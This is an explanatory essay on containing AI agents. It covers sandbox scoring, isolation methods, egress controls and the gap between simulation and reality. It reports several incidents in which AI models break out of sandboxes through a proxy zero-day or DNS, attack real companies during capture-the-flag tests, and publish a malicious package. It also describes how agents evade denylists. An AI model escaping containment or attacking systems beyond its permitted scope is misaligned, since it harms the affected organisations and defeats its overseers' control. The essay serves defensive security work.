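Another way to strengthen a boundary is to restrict what passes through its permitted channels. The shuffled yes-or-no answers in heavy containment come from Yampolskiy's work ranking kinds of communication with a confined AI. They are meant to leave the AI too little room to compose a message that could manipulate anyone.

Ten yes-or-no answers in an order the AI controls carry ten bits, as much as the tax program's bill in Lampson's example. If a shuffle permanently destroys the order, only the number of yeses gets through. That number has 11 possible values, from zero to ten, so it carries log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. But the operators then can't tell which of the ten statements are true. If they keep a key that restores the order, they can tell, but anyone who sees the restored list is exposed to all ten bits again.

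Babcock and colleagues also want to limit the information the AI receives. Personal details about the researchers, books on psychology or negotiation, and manuals for the machine it runs on could all help it plan an escape. Security engineers usually distrust secrecy as a defence, but it is more feasible here because the researchers control everything the system learns from. The light version leaves out sensitive material, perhaps using a filter. In the medium version, the AI deals only with a virtual world that contains few clues about the real one, as programs that learn Atari games already did. The heavy version would need a proof that nothing in that virtual world reveals anything important about the outside.

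Nobody knows how much a very capable system could work out from a few clues. Babcock and colleagues contrast two views. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligence could learn much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that it would need a great deal of gradual observation. The question matters less for large language models, since their training text already contains a great deal about psychology and computer security. An operator can still hide the details of a particular sandbox, but one of the measures O'Rahilly and Kaviani used to reduce escapes was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the agent. Describing the sandbox makes sense if the agent crosses boundaries to finish a task, but hiding the details makes more sense for an agent whose goal is to escape.

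### Scoring a coding agent's sandbox

None of these schemes gives a number to an actual sandbox. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a software developer published in March 2026, does. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the agent can ignore or get round it.
- 2: separate software enforces it, although the operator can change the settings.
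- 3: the operating system's kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: hardware enforces it, or the thing at risk does not exist inside the sandbox, as when there is no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the operator can adjust each layer, and tags show which computers the sandbox runs on.

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its code and is considering two sandboxes. Both are invented, but the strengths below follow the scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

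| Layer | Sandbox A | Strength | Sandbox B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | Small virtual machine | 4 | Ordinary container | 2 |
| Limits on computing resources | Fixed when the machine starts | 4 | Platform quotas | 2 |
| Access to files | Separate disk with a copy of the project | 4 | Software that checks every file path | 2 |
| Access to the network | Open internet | 0 | Proxy that the agent cannot go round | 2 |
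| Passwords and keys | All visible to the agent | 0 | Only approved ones passed in | 2 |
| Control over actions | None | 0 | Software that checks each action against a policy | 2 |
| Records of what it did | Log of every command | 2 | Log of every command | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.0** | | **2.0** |

The sandboxes have the same average but are very different. In Sandbox A, the agent can read a key to the company's cloud storage and use it over the open network to delete customer data, even if the virtual machine works perfectly. The agent doesn't need ill will to do this. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how an agent asked to set up a login to the code-sharing site GitHub might read a file of saved passwords to save the user a step.

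The taxonomy sets minimum scores for the layers relevant to each of seven threats, such as stealing data or reaching other systems, rather than averaging the scores. For example, a sandbox fully addresses data theft only if files, network and keys all score at least 2. Sandbox A fully addresses two of the seven threats, breaking out to the host and exhausting its resources. Sandbox B fully addresses every threat except breaking out to the host, for which it gets partial credit because full credit requires a separation score of at least 3. A more generous scorer might give Sandbox A's keys a 1, the score the taxonomy gives a commercial product whose secrets the agent can read freely. That would raise Sandbox A's average above Sandbox B's but leave every threat rating unchanged.

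According to the taxonomy, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed keys, which gives a false sense of security. Sandbox B isn't a safe choice for a leading agent either, because an agent that breaks out of the container also escapes every restriction that operates inside it. The better option is to keep Sandbox A's virtual machine and add a network filter, a service that holds the keys outside the sandbox, and a policy check on actions. The taxonomy recommends combining products in this way and taking the highest score at each layer. Taking the highest score assumes that the products don't interfere with each other, so the combination needs its own test.

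### Why a good score is not a certificate

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, applies the taxonomy to the sandbox from which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Public accounts called the sandbox "highly isolated" but did not specify the isolation mechanism, resource limits or file access. He rates the network a 2 because a single proxy controlled outbound access. The models found a zero-day in the proxy and got through.

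That failure shows that the thresholds can be too low for a capable agent. A sandbox counts as fully addressing the threat of reaching other systems if its network and its separation from the host both score at least 2. If "highly isolated" meant at least a 2 for separation, OpenAI's sandbox would have met that standard, yet the agent reached other systems anyway. The scores describe how a boundary should work when its software has no serious flaws, and the thresholds are the same whatever agent is inside. A 2 may be adequate for an agent that exploits only obvious mistakes, but if the agent can find zero-days, the operator should require a 3 or 4 at the layers that matter and still not rely on any single layer.

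The Coder executive also points out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen keys, and that it does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. He still considers it close to a standard definition of "sandboxed", but the first version is awaiting review by other developers, and no standards body has endorsed it. It covers 26 products, but nearly all of their scores come from reading documentation. The project provides a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, and under its own rules a preliminary score card should not be treated as a security audit.

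RAND's five security levels have more institutional weight, but they measure how well a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, are protected from theft by people. Each level corresponds to one of five groups of attackers and includes all the measures from the levels below it. Level 2 keeps weights on servers and off employees' own devices, level 3 restricts the software through which staff can use them, and level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

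Those speed limits show why meeting one of the levels does not mean that an agent is contained. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing one terabyte would take 1,000 days, but a few kilobytes of attack code would get through in less than a second. An agent can escape without copying its own weights, so a laboratory could protect the weights very well and still run agents in poor sandboxes.

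RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and not every expert it consulted supported all of its conclusions. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, is turning the top level of these benchmarks into a standard. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the first draft, acknowledge the threat from misaligned models but have not yet included any measures specific to it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind AI systems, which can leak in a short conversation, but it does not cover the agent's sandbox either.

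### What each step up in strength costs

For the company with the coding agent, the first improvements are easy. A service that holds the keys outside the sandbox takes some effort to set up, but the agent can still do nearly all its work. Restricting the network to approved sites has greater drawbacks, because the agent can no longer read documentation elsewhere and someone has to maintain the list. Removing the network closes the main route for stealing data and reaching other systems, but the agent can no longer download the software packages that many repairs need. Requiring human approval for risky actions takes staff time and slows the work.

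An air gap is a much bigger step, because most coding agents rely on a model that runs in the developer's data centre. The company would have to bring the model inside the boundary and then protect its weights too. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard for AI laboratories that can do this, but even there, large transfers between the most protected areas would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies have little incentive to go this far, because each extra layer costs much more than the last while many of the benefits go to society. Heavy containment would make the agent useless as a programmer, because a repair of 4,000 characters contains about 32,000 bits and the agent would need about 32,000 yes-or-no answers to deliver it.

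Anthropic weighs the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do against what is lost by not using the agent. It argues that this loss is growing fast enough to favour adoption, provided developers can limit the damage. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, although in April 2026 it also judged the potential damage from Mythos Preview too great for a general release. For a level 2 coding agent, it is almost always worth using a separate virtual machine, restricting the network and storing keys outside the agent's environment. If the agent can find zero-days and the job requires an open network and powerful keys, the company should give the job to a weaker model or divide it up.

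A boundary stronger than people will tolerate can also backfire. Babcock and colleagues warn that a researcher who runs into an awkward restriction may break something essential to get around it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a slower version, practical drift, in which a good safety record makes people complacent and daily practice moves away from the written procedure. If a list of approved websites interrupts developers' work several times a day, they will probably keep adding sites until the list allows almost everything.

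## How far the gap between simulation and reality protects

Besides barriers such as virtual machines, network filters and air gaps, Williams and Yampolskiy count on the distributional shift that a narrow AI meets when it leaves its simulator. This shift adds no expense or inconvenience, and nobody has to maintain it. An operator who trusts it can keep many level 1 and level 2 systems behind a fairly light boundary, but she has less protection than she thinks if the shift fails to stop them.

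### The argument in four steps

Williams and Yampolskiy give the argument two sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A narrow agent learns whatever regularities of its simulator raise its score, including some that exist only there.
2. Many of these regularities fail outside the simulator.
3. The agent's skills fail with them, so it can do little harm outside even if something lets it out.
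4. The closer the simulator is to reality, the fewer regularities fail, so agents trained in realistic simulators call for more caution.

The Qbert player fits this perfectly, since the joystick movements that triggered its bug would achieve nothing anywhere else.

Step 2 is less safe for other systems. The image classifiers rely on pixel patterns invisible to people, and Williams and Yampolskiy themselves report that such patterns carry over to other datasets and to the real world. So a trick that looks like a quirk of the training pictures may also work outside training.

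An agent can do damage by failing at its task, but Step 3 treats an agent that fails as harmless. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called "bursting" in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings to the machinery they run. A controller could work steadily for a long time and then start oscillating, because the steady period had given it too little information to keep its settings right. Its designers could not predict the fault because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant. A shift between training and use can therefore make an accident more likely even though it makes a competent attack less likely.

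### A ceiling on error but no floor

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a theorem about how badly a system can do when it moves from one setting to another. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no. The source domain is the setting where the classifier trained, the target domain is the setting where people use it, and its error in either is the probability that it answers wrongly. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is:

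target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The divergence depends on the kind of classifier. Any two classifiers of that kind disagree with each other at some rate in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The best joint error is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that a single classifier of that kind can achieve.

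The trained classifier can be wrong in the target domain only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time in its simulator, the divergence is 0.80 and the best joint error is 0.05. Its error outside the simulator is then at most 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.50, which a coin flip would match if yes and no are equally common. This ceiling doesn't show that the gap is a strong barrier, because the actual error could be 0.05 or even zero.

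An invented case shows how far the theorem's ceiling can be from an agent's actual error. The agent has to judge whether a command has worked. Programs conventionally return 0 when they succeed and another number when they fail, and the agent goes by that number. Messages are always in English in the simulator and never in English outside it. Two other classifiers, one that always answers yes and one that answers yes only to English messages, agree on every case in the simulator and on none outside it, so the divergence is 2, its maximum. The agent's error in the simulator and the best joint error are both zero, so the ceiling, which counts half the divergence, is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The theorem therefore allows the agent to be wrong every time outside the simulator, but the agent is never wrong, because the number it relies on means the same thing in both places.

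The theorem supports the fourth step of the argument much better than the third. If the divergence falls to 0.10 and the other terms stay the same, the ceiling on error drops to 0.15, so the agent must be right at least 85% of the time outside. A low divergence can therefore guarantee that a skill carries over, but when the divergence is high, the skill may or may not carry over.

Operators can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell simulated samples from real ones. The best classifier sorts 70% of samples correctly at a divergence of 0.80 and 52.5% at 0.10, which is hardly better than guessing. An operator whose simulated and real logs are that hard to tell apart should not count on the gap as a barrier.

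She cannot estimate the best joint error in the same way, because that requires correct answers from the target domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists many later bounds, most of which also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. The survey also covers hardness results, which concern when learning in one domain cannot be relied on to work in another. These results do not help someone who wants a barrier, because she needs assurance that the agent will fail.

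The theorem also concerns single answers, and an escape may take many. If an attempt needs 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 85% of the time, it completes about 4% of its attempts. This supports Williams and Yampolskiy's argument. But an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent that checks its own results can correct a wrong step instead of starting again.

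### Robots trained to cross the gap

Robotics engineers have spent years trying to close the gap between simulation and reality, because demonstrations on real robots are slow and expensive to collect. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random and deliberately unrealistic textures (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). This technique, domain randomization, varies the simulation so much that the real world looks like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

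A crude simulator with enough variety can also produce skills that work outside it, which weakens the advice to judge an agent by how realistic its simulator is. Realism still matters somewhat. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually begin by building a simulator close to the real set-up and calibrating it, so that the random variations cover what the robot will meet. Anyone using a simulator to decide how cautious to be should therefore consider its variety as well as its realism.

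Several projects in 2026 trained robot control policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot for tasks such as picking up a hat from low down and placing it on a cabinet. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) tested a model that predicts video along with the robot's actions.

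| Work | Task | Real-world success after training in simulation | Comparison with real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up objects and placing them on a table | 79.2% of 120 trials | 39.2% for a leading model trained on real data |
| Yang and colleagues | Three jobs that combine walking and handling | 66.7% of 60 trials, from 800 demonstrations per task | 46.7%, from 100 demonstrations per task |
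| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer* | Handling objects with a robot arm | 35% on average, 10 trials per task | Lower, from 10 or 50 demonstrations per task |

Much of simulation's advantage comes from the volume of data it provides. When Yang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task from each source, the success rate was 43.3% with simulated demonstrations and 46.7% with real ones, a difference of two trials in 60. The gap between simulation and reality also hasn't closed. The *MolmoB0T* robot opened a door in only two of nine trials, although hardware faults were partly responsible.

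These robots also had engineers preparing them to move from simulation to reality, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy have in mind agents that nobody meant to release. *AffordSim* (2026) gives some idea of how much this preparation matters. One model put a real banana on a real plate in 50% of trials, but in only 10% when its training simulations had not varied the positions of the objects. These figures are rough, with ten trials per setting, but they suggest that the gap usually holds back an agent from a single unvarying simulator.

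Yang and colleagues also found that much of the remaining gap came from the images. More realistic images raised the number of completed tasks from 3 in 20 to 7 in 20. In another experiment, they trained a robot on 25 real and 25 simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. They then replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones, keeping the simulated actions. After training on this version, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials, so the simulated movements had not caused the earlier failures.

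### Why the gap is thin for language-model agents

A language-model agent working at a command line reads text, which consists of the same characters in a test as outside it, so the agent has no equivalent of the badly rendered table that the robot sees in simulation.

A large language model learns first from records of the real world, including software manuals, source code and accounts of security flaws, and developers put it into simulated exercises only later. Williams and Yampolskiy picture the reverse, an agent that is trained in a simulator and would then have to cope with reality. The language model's tools are also the same in both settings, because a container's command line is the same software that runs on commercial servers.

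Simulations still differ from real systems. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the weaknesses are often planted and nobody defends the machines. The names, the data and the machines' supposed owners are also invented, but these details mostly affect what the agent ought to do and hardly change its abilities. An agent that mistakes a real company for an invented one is just as capable, but has one less reason to hold back.

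### Live targets in a simulated exercise

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed.

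All six runs used capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. In these exercises, a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, and nobody had set limits on where it could look for the flag.

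In four of the runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and attacked it instead. It extracted login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact of the three incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 found invented setup instructions for a company's developers, which included installing a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It persisted through the steps needed to get an account, at one point trying to obtain money for a phone number so that it could register an email address. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages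 for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Organisations can guard against such attacks by installing only approved packages and running scanners without valuable credentials.

The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its intended target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses.

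Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but few of the runs may have offered Claude a live target, so this rate doesn't measure how likely it is to attack a real company when it has an open connection and orders to break in. The techniques it used are more informative. Claude relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login, so nothing about the real world was unfamiliar enough to stop it.

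Other developers later gave similar accounts. Meta said its model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the company's internal systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes on his weblog that Google has confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

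### Misconfiguration and breakout

According to Anthropic, the Claude models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day to get through a barrier. Anthropic found no sign that the Claude models had deliberately tried to escape. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported that they "broke out" of an isolated environment.

Both cases are escapes, but only a breakout shows that a system can get through a barrier. The Claude incidents show what three models did where there was no barrier, so they are no reason to raise an estimate of how well those models can break out of a sandbox. They do show a flaw in the boundary, which was only a sentence in the prompt and could not block access to the internet.

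Breakouts and misconfigurations also need different remedies. After a breakout, the operator has to fix the flaw and add a layer that would have held despite it. A misconfiguration is much easier to prevent, since someone can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test begins. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. Clarifying the scope would be worth doing, but another instruction in the prompt would not block access to the internet.

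The distinction makes little difference to the companies whose systems the models entered. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes are this high and asks for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. The letter also refers to the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access, which describes OpenAI's breakout better than Anthropic's open connection. A containment standard would need to cover both breakouts and open connections, because testing how hard a sandbox is to break does not show whether someone left it connected to the internet.

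### What the models took their targets for

The models' written reasoning shows how each of them interpreted the signs that its target was real.

| Model | What it noticed | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The systems it had entered were in live use | The company was real; in two runs, it must still be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four |
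| Mythos 5 | On the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack | It was in a simulation | Published the package and never reconsidered |
| Internal research model | The machine it had entered sat in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | The target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 had written that a real attack would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed the worry because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections, and because it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. A model's training text ends before the model is used, so the correct date can easily look wrong to it. This distributional shift did nothing to stop the attack, and it contributed to the model's conclusion that the attack was harmless.

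Realistic tests make such mistakes more likely. Cybersecurity exercises include convincing details on purpose, and Anthropic points out that realism is therefore not clear evidence that a target is real. This is a second reason to be cautious with realistic simulators, since an agent used to them has more trouble noticing when it has left one.

Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because the models faced different scenarios, the newest one found an unusually clear clue, and it had already broken into a company by the time it stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the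 runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company four times and never stopped.

### Raising an AI inside a simulated world

The exercises that went wrong used small fictional scenarios set in a world the models already knew about. A much more ambitious proposal is to train an AI entirely inside a simulated world, so that it never learns of people, laboratories or the internet and has no outside world to try to reach. The virtual world in Babcock and colleagues' medium containment is a step in this direction. Existing language models already know too much about the outside, so a developer would have to start over with a system that learned only from the simulated world, and that system might well be much less capable.

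A related proposal relies on the AI's doubt rather than its ignorance. Developers would train the AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When they deployed it in the real world, it would still suspect that someone was watching from outside and would hesitate to seize power. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI would see through this, because the real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist and holds far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The real world also reacts to the AI in ways that would be very hard to fake. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day. Its operators could easily simulate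 a billion foolish trades, but not a billion intelligent ones.

These are reasons to think that an AI would recognise reality when it got there. They apply less strongly to an AI that has never left its simulation, because it has no larger world to compare the simulation with. It might still notice that nothing in its world could have produced it.

Existing models give mixed evidence on whether an AI can tell a test from reality. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested and changes its approach to suit the kind of test. Mythos 5, however, mistook the real internet for a test. A superintelligent AI might do far better, but its ability to tell the difference remains a prediction.

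The Mythos 5 case weakens the proposal more than it weakens the objections. The proposal assumes that an AI will hold back if it suspects it is in a simulation, but Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed it was in one. The suspicion makes an AI hold back only if the AI also thinks that whoever runs the simulation wants it to, and the designers of a capture-the-flag exercise want an attack.

Even if a simulated world fooled the AI completely, people couldn't benefit from the AI without letting some information pass between that world and ours. To have it design a drug, for example, they would have to tell it about the chemistry of the disease, which is information about our world. Somebody would then manufacture and swallow the molecule it designed, so the AI would also affect our world. For this reason, Chalmers considered a completely leakproof simulation pointless.

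Mathematics comes closest to an exception, since a theorem holds in any world. The operators could pose a conjecture, have an ordinary program check the AI's proof, and look only at a single bit: whether the proof passed. Their choice of conjecture would still tell the AI a little about them, and the operators would learn that the theorem was true without learning why.

Ben-David and colleagues' bound shows why more careful simulation does not remove the difficulty. If samples from the simulated world are hard to tell apart from samples of ours, the divergence is low, and whatever the AI learns there will tend to work here, including how to break into computers. An AI that learns in a very different world may be less dangerous in ours, but for the same reason it is less likely to solve the problems people built it for.

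## Securing the software boundary

A coding agent at a command line will find little outside its sandbox that is unfamiliar enough to stop it, so the software around it has to do the stopping. The company that wants its bugs fixed can build that boundary in seven steps:

1. List what the task needs.
2. Deny everything else.
3. Isolate the agent's programs from the host.
4. Restrict egress to the services on the list.
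5. Give each run its own credentials.
6. Erase anything that one run could leave for another.
7. Patch every program that the boundary depends on.

To fix a bug, the agent needs a copy of one project, the tools to build and test it, some software packages, a way to hand back its changes and a connection to the language model that drives it. It does not need the company's other projects, its customer database or an engineer's saved passwords. Listing what the agent needs comes first because the later steps don't have to protect anything it never receives.

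Many operators do the second step backwards and write a denylist, which names the commands an agent may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test of 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers' software ran them in a sandbox to check them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. There are many ways to delete a file, and whoever writes a denylist has to think of all of them. An allowlist names only what the agent may do, so a forgotten entry blocks some legitimate work until someone reports it.

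### Five ways to isolate a program

A program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for anything it cannot do alone, such as opening a file or sending data. Isolation methods differ mainly in which code handles these calls. That code belongs to the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose flaws can breach the boundary. The trusted computing base also includes the processor, whichever method the operator chooses.

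| Method | Software that must be free of exploitable flaws | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, including its enforcement of the sandbox's rules | High, because the agent uses software already on the host |
| Container | The host's kernel and the program that sets up the container | Fairly high, but someone has to build and update a bundle of files |
| User-space kernel | The substitute kernel or the host's kernel behind it, since a full breakout generally needs a flaw in both | Some programming tools fail |
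| Lightweight virtual machine | The program that runs the virtual machine, and the host kernel's support for it | Few virtual devices, and a second operating system to maintain |
| Full virtual machine | The same, plus the code that imitates each extra device | Runs almost any software, but starts slowly and uses more memory |

A process sandbox runs an ordinary program under extra rules, and the kernel refuses any system call or file access that breaks them. *Sandlock* (2026), a process sandbox for agent-written code, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds and run at nearly full speed. Startup time matters when a Python script finishes in 50 milliseconds. But permitted calls go straight to the host's kernel, which has millions of lines of code.

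A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, points out that a kernel flaw affects all the containers on a host because they share its kernel. Containers run at close to full speed, although *Sandlock* considers their set-up excessive for a very short job. They are not always stronger than process sandboxes. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, ranks containers below lightweight virtual machines but does not rank them against Apple's own process sandbox, because which is stronger depends on the attacker.

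A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs on the host as an ordinary program and handles most of the agent's system calls itself. The best known is Google's gVisor. An attacker who takes over gVisor controls only a program with few privileges and still has to get past the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% for sequential file reads. Its agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from their language model, so the overhead barely slows them. A coding agent that builds a large project reads far more files, so gVisor would slow it more.

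In a virtual machine, the agent's system calls go to the machine's own kernel. To reach the host, the agent has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates the hardware, or the host kernel's support for it. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon built for short cloud jobs, imitates only a few devices and starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. A full virtual machine imitates more devices, such as a display, and each one adds host code that has to handle whatever the agent sends it.

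That extra code can determine whether an agent escapes. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a full virtual machine three times, the last time with zero-days, but did not escape from Firecracker. The model had the advantage of running on the host and being able to examine the software it had to defeat. However, it crashed the host during the Firecracker attempt, and the tester thinks it might have escaped with more time. A lightweight virtual machine is still the sensible minimum for an agent of that ability.

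Operators who combine methods should choose layers with different weaknesses. A single kernel flaw can defeat a container inside another container, but escaping a process sandbox inside a virtual machine usually takes two flaws in different software. Babcock and colleagues recommended such dissimilar layers in 2017. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using them for research, with sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines around the work, and perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI adds that the July attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

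### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Strong isolation does little good if the program that enforces the agent's rules runs inside the same boundary as the agent. This program, the supervisor, decides which files and sites the agent may use, and it often holds the passwords and writes the log. If the supervisor and the agent share a virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine's kernel can change the rules and edit the log without reaching the host.

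*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine. The processor keeps each machine's memory private from the other and from the host, except for a small area the two machines share to pass requests. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so every request to read a file or contact a site goes through the supervisor. An agent that controls its own kernel still faces the same rules and can't read the passwords.

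The design relies on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine. On a development board, it reduced file performance and increased the delay of short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network throughput by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the slowdown to have little effect on typical agent tasks, which spend much of their time waiting for a model. They do not claim to have removed every timing channel. The supervisor also cannot determine whether a permitted action is a good idea.

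### Why permitted services are often the weak point

Operators writing egress rules usually consider what data could leave through each permitted destination. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that they should also consider what each destination can reach. A flaw that lets the agent take over a permitted service is a flaw in the boundary, because the agent gains that service's connections and privileges.

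The proxy that OpenAI's models broke through was a permitted service of this kind. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) identifies it as a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. A stronger virtual machine would not have stopped the models, because they attacked the proxy over a connection they were allowed to use.

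GitLab recommends four measures for such a proxy:

- Block the functions that an agent never needs for downloading packages, such as those that change settings or renew access rights.
- Let the proxy contact only the package registries it serves.
- Watch its traffic, which is normally monotonous, for long connections, large uploads or repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

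The second measure would have helped OpenAI but might not have been enough. GitLab says the models used the proxy's internet connection, while The Hacker News reports OpenAI's account that they moved through other machines until they found one with open internet access. The proxy therefore also needs to be separated from the rest of the company's network. The registries should let systems inside the boundary download packages but not publish them, since Claude Mythos 5 did its damage by publishing a package on one.

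Egress rules also have to cover traffic that people rarely think of as communication, such as domain name system (DNS) lookups. A computer uses these to find a website's numerical address before contacting it. Cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The operator can close this route by answering lookups inside the boundary from a fixed list. The connection to the agent's own model has to stay open, but a rule can limit it to one address and one account.

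### Three ways to install a package

Repairs often need software packages that the agent does not have. The company can give the agent an open internet connection, route its requests through a package proxy, or start every run from a preloaded image, a disk copy that already contains the packages. All three leave the connection to the model in place.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What stands in its way | Work lost |
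|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Any site, including those that accept uploads | Only the defences of the sites themselves | None |
| Package proxy | The proxy, and whatever the proxy can reach if the agent takes it over | The proxy's software and the limits on its connections | Packages outside the approved registries, and documentation on other sites |
| Preloaded image | Nothing beyond its own disk and the model | The virtual machine and the rule that admits only the model | Anything nobody foresaw, until someone rebuilds the image |

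Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 repairs, 85 need only packages the project already uses, 12 need another package from a registry, and three need a file from some other website. With an open connection, the agent can attempt all 100 immediately. With a proxy, it can attempt 97, and with a preloaded image, 85. The other 15 must wait until a separate machine, which the agent can't contact, has fetched the missing files for a new image. If that takes a day and the repairs aren't urgent, the delay does little harm. The proxy avoids 12 of these delays, but it is a server the agent can attack during every run, including the 85 that don't need it.

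A preloaded package can be malicious as easily as one from a registry, but the company can scan the image before any agent starts, and a malicious package on it can't send data to an outside server. Someone also has to rebuild the image when a package needs a security update.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a much larger version of this design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents can learn to browse without accessing live sites. In August, before announcing the change, OpenAI said that higher security standards for its research environments had already caused "great cost and delays".

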